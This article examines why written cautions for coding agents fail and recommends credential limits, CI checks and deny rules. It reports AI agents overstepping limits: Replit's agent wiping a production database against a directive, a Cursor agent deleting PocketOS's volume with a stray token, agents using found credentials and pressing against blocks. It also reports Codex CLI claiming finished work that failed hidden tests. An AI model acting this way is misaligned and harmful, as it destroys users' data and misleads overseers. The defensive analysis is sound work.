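In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for users. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to the agent's count, which Tom's Hardware reported.

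The caution was in a project file. 80 Level reproduced a message from the agent admitting that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission and violated "the explicit directive in replit.md." Analytics India Magazine gives the directive as "No more changes without explicit permission." The agent evidently had this text when it wrote the message. It probably also had it when it ran the command, but no published log confirms this.

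The agent's stated motive deserves less weight. It wrote that it had panicked because the database appeared empty, and that it had expected the command to be safe. A model asked to explain a past action composes its answer from the conversation, and that answer may not match what led to the action. It is also unclear from the message whether something else had already emptied the database.

The agent could do this damage only because it had write access to production while working on a development version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible" and said the company had backups (quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*).

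The second accident happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates it to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when a credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

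Crane published the agent's explanation, which quotes a rule against destructive Git commands that the user has not requested. Crane describes the rule as consistent with both Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, but does not reproduce the project rules. The quoted rule doesn't mention storage volumes, so the case is weak evidence that an instruction file failed. A ban on changing production might not have helped either, because the agent wrote that it assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

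The agent's access is much better documented. It found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens also let their holders delete volumes. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too, and PocketOS initially had to restore a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company later recovered all the data. At the time, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours in its dashboard but not in its API. The API now has the same delay, which protects customers regardless of what their agents' instructions contain.

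No known caution covered the third accident. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the original Reddit post. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment and mistook Windows junctions, which are links to folders elsewhere, for ordinary folders. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written. The script followed the links into the live project and damaged the local Git history.

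| Accident | Where the caution was | Evidence that the agent had it | Access that allowed the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Project file | The agent cited the file afterwards | A development agent could change the production database |
| PocketOS | Cursor's system prompt, and project rules that the founder did not publish | The agent quoted a rule about Git commands afterwards | A stray token could delete any volume |
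| 48,000 files | None reported | None | The test folder linked to live files |

These cases show two ways a written caution can fail, but not how often it happens, because uneventful sessions go unreported. Replit's agent broke a rule that plainly applied. The other two agents apparently misidentified what they were deleting, and an agent that treats live data as test data has no reason to apply a warning about live data.

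### A rules file and a gate in the same experiment

Dhuri tested what a rules file adds at a security boundary, with a gate for comparison, and deposited the hypotheses and analysis code in a research archive before the run in October 2026. In the first of the experiment's two parts, four agents did three-step coding tasks in small repositories Dhuri had built. Claude Code worked on 20 repositories, and Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) each worked on about 12. Each agent worked under three conditions: no instruction file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules.

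The second part used another 20 repositories, each with one of four types of boundary that the agent was not supposed to cross: a service that refused access, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in the project's content, or a suspicious software package. The rules file gained one extra rule about that boundary. Three of the agents took part, which gave 15 runs per condition for each type. Dhuri turned off the vendors' permission prompts to isolate the effect of the file.

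The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock online service. It compared each request with a fixed list, without using a model, and blocked and logged the forbidden ones. It covered every type of boundary except the package type.

Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but because of a script error, they ran only with it. The study therefore couldn't make its main comparison of how often agents would have crossed the boundaries with and without the rules. Agents tried to cross in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. A difference of one run is too small to show whether the file helped. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek.

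With the neutral file and no gate, similar requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused some of them. These runs can't replace the missing comparison because they differed from the rules-file runs in both the file and the gate.

One secondary result suggests that a written rule can change behavior. OpenCode used an access credential it had found in the repository in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. The rules file prohibited using credentials the agent had not been given for the task. With that file, OpenCode tried to use one in only one run of five, and the gate blocked the attempt. Five runs per condition are very few, but the same behavior destroyed PocketOS's database. However, agents sought confirmation before a destructive step less often with the file (8 of 15 runs) than without it (11 of 15).

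### One rule, two readings

The rules file had a clearer effect on ordinary coding tasks. Dhuri scored the agents' work with hidden tests.

| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex CLI's fall came from applying one rule strictly. The file required an idempotency key for any operation that a client might retry, such as a payment. The key is a unique label that lets a server recognize a repeated request, so that it doesn't charge a customer twice, for example. Codex CLI wrote code that required keys even where the task hadn't mentioned them. The hidden tests didn't send any, so the code rejected their requests.

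The file supported both readings. It required agents to implement exactly what each task specified, but also to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete, and its own tests had passed, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Those 11 steps came from only four repositories, because an error in the first step carried over into the next two, so the size of the drop may not generalize.

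The web shop's rewritten caution expressly allows test migrations so that agents don't read it too strictly. A gate avoids this problem because its list has the same effect on every agent.

Dhuri also looked at whether agents followed the rules less closely at later steps. Suspected violations rose by 2.18 per 100 added lines between the first step and the third, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 4.96, so the result was inconclusive. The automatic checks were also unreliable, since all 31 problems they flagged in the finished code were false alarms. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the decline that McMillan found.

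### Turning the file into automatic checks

*ContextCov* presents a method for turning written rules into automated checks, which are meant to enforce them consistently. A conventional program splits an instruction file into separate rules and records the headings above each one, and a language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. A coding agent then writes a small program to check each rule. Some of these programs intercept forbidden commands before they run, while others look for banned code patterns or imports between parts of the project that should stay separate. An agent that breaks a rule receives an error naming the rule, so it can correct itself.

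In the test, GPT-5.2 worked on 300 bug fixes from 12 repositories. The repositories had no instruction files for agents, so a model wrote them from the projects' documentation and settings.

| Set-up | Tasks that ended with no detected violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File plus feedback from a second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File plus automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

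The 88.3% probably overstates the advantage, because the checks that scored the results had also given the agent up to five rounds of feedback. The checks are also sometimes wrong, as people who reviewed 384 violations they flagged in existing code judged 82.8% to be real. The increase in fixed bugs is more independent because it comes from the benchmark's own tests, but it amounts to 13 tasks out of 300. At the least, it suggests that the checks did not make the agent worse at fixing bugs.

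The remaining violations all concerned the code itself rather than forbidden commands. This is encouraging for cautions about commands, although the checks would miss a dangerous command that they don't intercept.

Automatic translation can also widen a rule. *ContextCov* interprets ambiguous instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three competing package managers throughout the project. It might turn a badly worded caution about production migrations into a block on all migrations. Developers can review and edit the generated checks before using them, and the shop should do so. According to the paper, the system is meant to catch an honest agent's mistakes and is not a security sandbox.

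### What Claude Code can enforce without added code

Many coding agents have built-in controls. Yan compared the security rules in public CLAUDE.md files with the controls that Anthropic documents for Claude Code. A control matched a rule only if it covered the whole rule, including any condition and who must approve. Two security practitioners labeled a sample of 180 lines from the files, and Yan estimated from their labels that only 4.4% of security rules had a match. Looser standards for a match gave estimates of 14% to 17%.

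| Control | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule | Blocks tool calls, commands, file paths or web domains that match a pattern | Cannot judge whether an action is acceptable in a particular case |
| Ask rule | Requires approval before a matching action | Depends on the person who answers |
| Permission mode | Sets how approval works for the whole session | Too broad for a single caution |
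| File sandbox | Limits which files shell commands can reach | Covers only shell commands |
| Network sandbox | Limits which domains shell commands can contact | A list of allowed domains blocks nothing unless the strict setting is on |
| Managed settings | Apply an organization's policy that users cannot override | Can only enforce what the other controls can express |
| Hook | Runs the team's own code before or after a tool call | Someone has to write, test and maintain it |

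A deny rule fully covers "do not run rails credentials" because the caution names a command. It can't enforce "never commit secrets," which depends on what the files contain. A deny rule also can't enforce a caution to publish a package only when making a release, because it can match the publishing command but can't check whether a release is being made. A team can cover some of these cases with a hook, such as one that scans files for passwords before a commit. However, some hooks rely on a model's judgment, which brings back the uncertainty that enforcement is supposed to remove.

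These controls can only partly enforce the shop's original caution. A deny rule can block `make migrate`, but not every other way of changing the database. An ask rule can pause the command, but whoever is at the keyboard can approve it, maintainer or not, so the rule can't enforce "Ask a maintainer first."

A developer who has to approve dozens of harmless commands in an afternoon will probably start approving them without reading them, as people do with other security warnings. Approval prompts are most useful for rare actions, when the person has enough information to judge the request. "Run this command?" is a poor prompt if the command doesn't show which database it will change.

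Controls can also fail or be set up incorrectly. Crane cites an earlier case in which an agent deleted files despite instructions to stop, and a Cursor team member then acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode. The documentation is also easy to misread. Yan found after the labeling that the study's own reference table described one setting as restricting access to folders, when it grants access to more of them. A team should therefore try the forbidden action in a safe copy of the project before relying on a control.

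### Checks before merging and limits on access

Continuous integration (CI) is a service that runs automatic checks on each proposed change. It suits cautions about the contents of a change, because the team can block merging until the checks pass. The rule that nobody should edit an old migration is a good candidate:

```
changed=$(git diff --name-only --diff-filter=MDR \
  origin/main...HEAD -- db/migrations)
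if [ -n "$changed" ]; then
  echo "Add a new migration instead of editing: $changed"
  exit 1
fi
```

This script fails if the change modifies, deletes or renames an existing migration. It works the same way for every agent and human contributor. It can't enforce the production caution, because a migration changes the database when the command runs, possibly hours before the agent commits anything. The team should also require a maintainer's review for changes to the CI settings, since an agent could otherwise edit them to weaken the check.

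Limits on access take effect earlier. If an agent has no credential for the production database, it can't connect, whether it uses the usual command, direct SQL or its own script. The team doesn't have to list every dangerous command in advance or rely on the agent to recognize the danger. Such a limit would have protected PocketOS, where the agent misjudged what it was deleting.

Limited credentials also have weaknesses. The service has to offer them, and Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation or environment. Old credentials also tend to remain in settings files and scripts. Even a narrow credential can do harm, since an account that can only read customer records can still expose them.

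All of these gates require someone to specify the boundary in advance, as a command, a file path or an account's permissions. Dhuri notes that the gate in the experiment worked because its designer could list each forbidden request beforehand. No list can fully capture an instruction such as "don't make the checkout confusing for customers," so a team has to rely on the instruction file and human review to enforce it.

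### A rule for choosing

A low violation rate can still make an accident likely if agents face the same danger often enough. Suppose an agent breaks a caution in 1% of the sessions where it applies, and the sessions are independent. The chance of at least one violation in 200 such sessions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Violation rate per session | Chance of at least one violation in 200 sessions |
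|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 2% |

Whether 87% is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation would do. At a 1% violation rate, a team should expect about two violations in 200 sessions. A reviewer can fix both in a few minutes if the caution concerns naming style, but even one is unacceptable if the caution protects the only copy of customer records.

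Better wording might lower the violation rate, but a team would struggle to show that the rate was low enough. To keep the chance of any violation in 200 sessions below 5%, the rate must be below about 0.026% per session. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 11,700 test runs without a violation. Running a single task that many times would cost about $9,000, based on the cost per task in Dhuri's Claude Code runs.

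So a caution needs a gate when a single violation could cause serious harm that the team can't undo. When the team can find and reverse a violation with little effort, the instruction file may be enough, with an automatic check if one is easy to write. The table applies this rule to some typical cautions.

| Caution | Can the team undo a violation? | Can a fixed check recognize it? | Suitable protection |
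|---|---|---|---|
| Do not change the production database | Perhaps not | Yes, by the account that connects | No production credentials for agents |
| Do not send customer data outside the company | No | Only partly | No access to real customer data, and a restricted network |
| Never commit passwords | Not once others have a copy | Usually | A scan before the commit leaves the machine |
| Do not edit old migrations | Yes, before merging | Yes | A required CI check |
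| Follow the naming convention | Yes | Usually | A style checker |
| Keep functions easy to read | Yes | No | The instruction file and code review |

A team can sometimes move a danger into a less serious category by making the harm reversible. Railway did this when it delayed deletions by 48 hours. A backup does the same if the agent's credentials can't delete it and the team has practiced restoring it. Neither helps with leaked data, because the team can't undo the disclosure.

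The calculation assumes that violations in different sessions are independent. In practice, an outdated script might lead several agents to make the same mistake in one week. Both a year with no violations and several violations close together would then be more likely than the formula gives.

### Enforcing the database caution

The shop's database caution needs a gate outside the file because a bad migration can destroy customer records. The caution also tells the agent what not to do, and the evidence on whether agents follow such rules is discouraging.

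The most important step is to remove production credentials from every agent session. The shop should delete `PROD_DATABASE_URL` from developers' ordinary environments and search for copies in old scripts and settings files. It should also change the password in case the search misses a copy. Agents can then still write migrations and run them on the local test database, but they cannot apply them to production.

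Maintainers can apply migrations through a deployment job that holds the only credential that can change the production database's structure. GitHub, for example, can withhold a job's secrets until a named reviewer approves the job. An agent that runs under a maintainer's account may be able to use the maintainer's permissions, so a second person should approve the job from an account the agent can't use.

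The shop's website also needs database access to record orders. Its account should be able to add and change records but not alter or drop tables, which limits the damage if an agent obtains the password. Backups belong in a separate account that neither the website nor the developers' agents can access.

A deny rule is a useful addition for developers who use Claude Code. It goes in the project's shared settings file:

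```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(make migrate)"]
  }
}
```

This blocks the familiar command and leaves `make migrate-test` available. It doesn't cover direct SQL, other coding agents or other commands that apply migrations, so it can't replace the limits on credentials. The shop could also change `make migrate` to exit when run outside the deployment job, with a message to leave the migration for a maintainer. Users of every tool would see that message.

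The caution should stay in AGENTS.md even after the shop sets up the gate. Without it, an agent that can't connect to production might treat the failure as a problem to solve, as OpenAI's models sometimes did when they hit a barrier in the company's tests. In one of Dhuri's runs, the gate blocked seven requests from an agent that kept trying. The caution lets the agent finish legitimately by listing the migration under "Needs a maintainer."

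A small team that can't separate its credentials right away should use agents on that project only if it has tested backups, an ask rule for database commands, and a maintainer to answer the prompts. This still relies on a person's attention, so it makes sense only as a temporary measure.

The shop should test the gate in the same safe copy it uses to test the caution, by having a person try to change the stand-in database with the permissions an agent would have. In daily use, the shop should log refused connections and blocked commands. Each may be a case where the caution failed, so over time the shop can learn from the log how often that happens in real work, without risking its customers' records.
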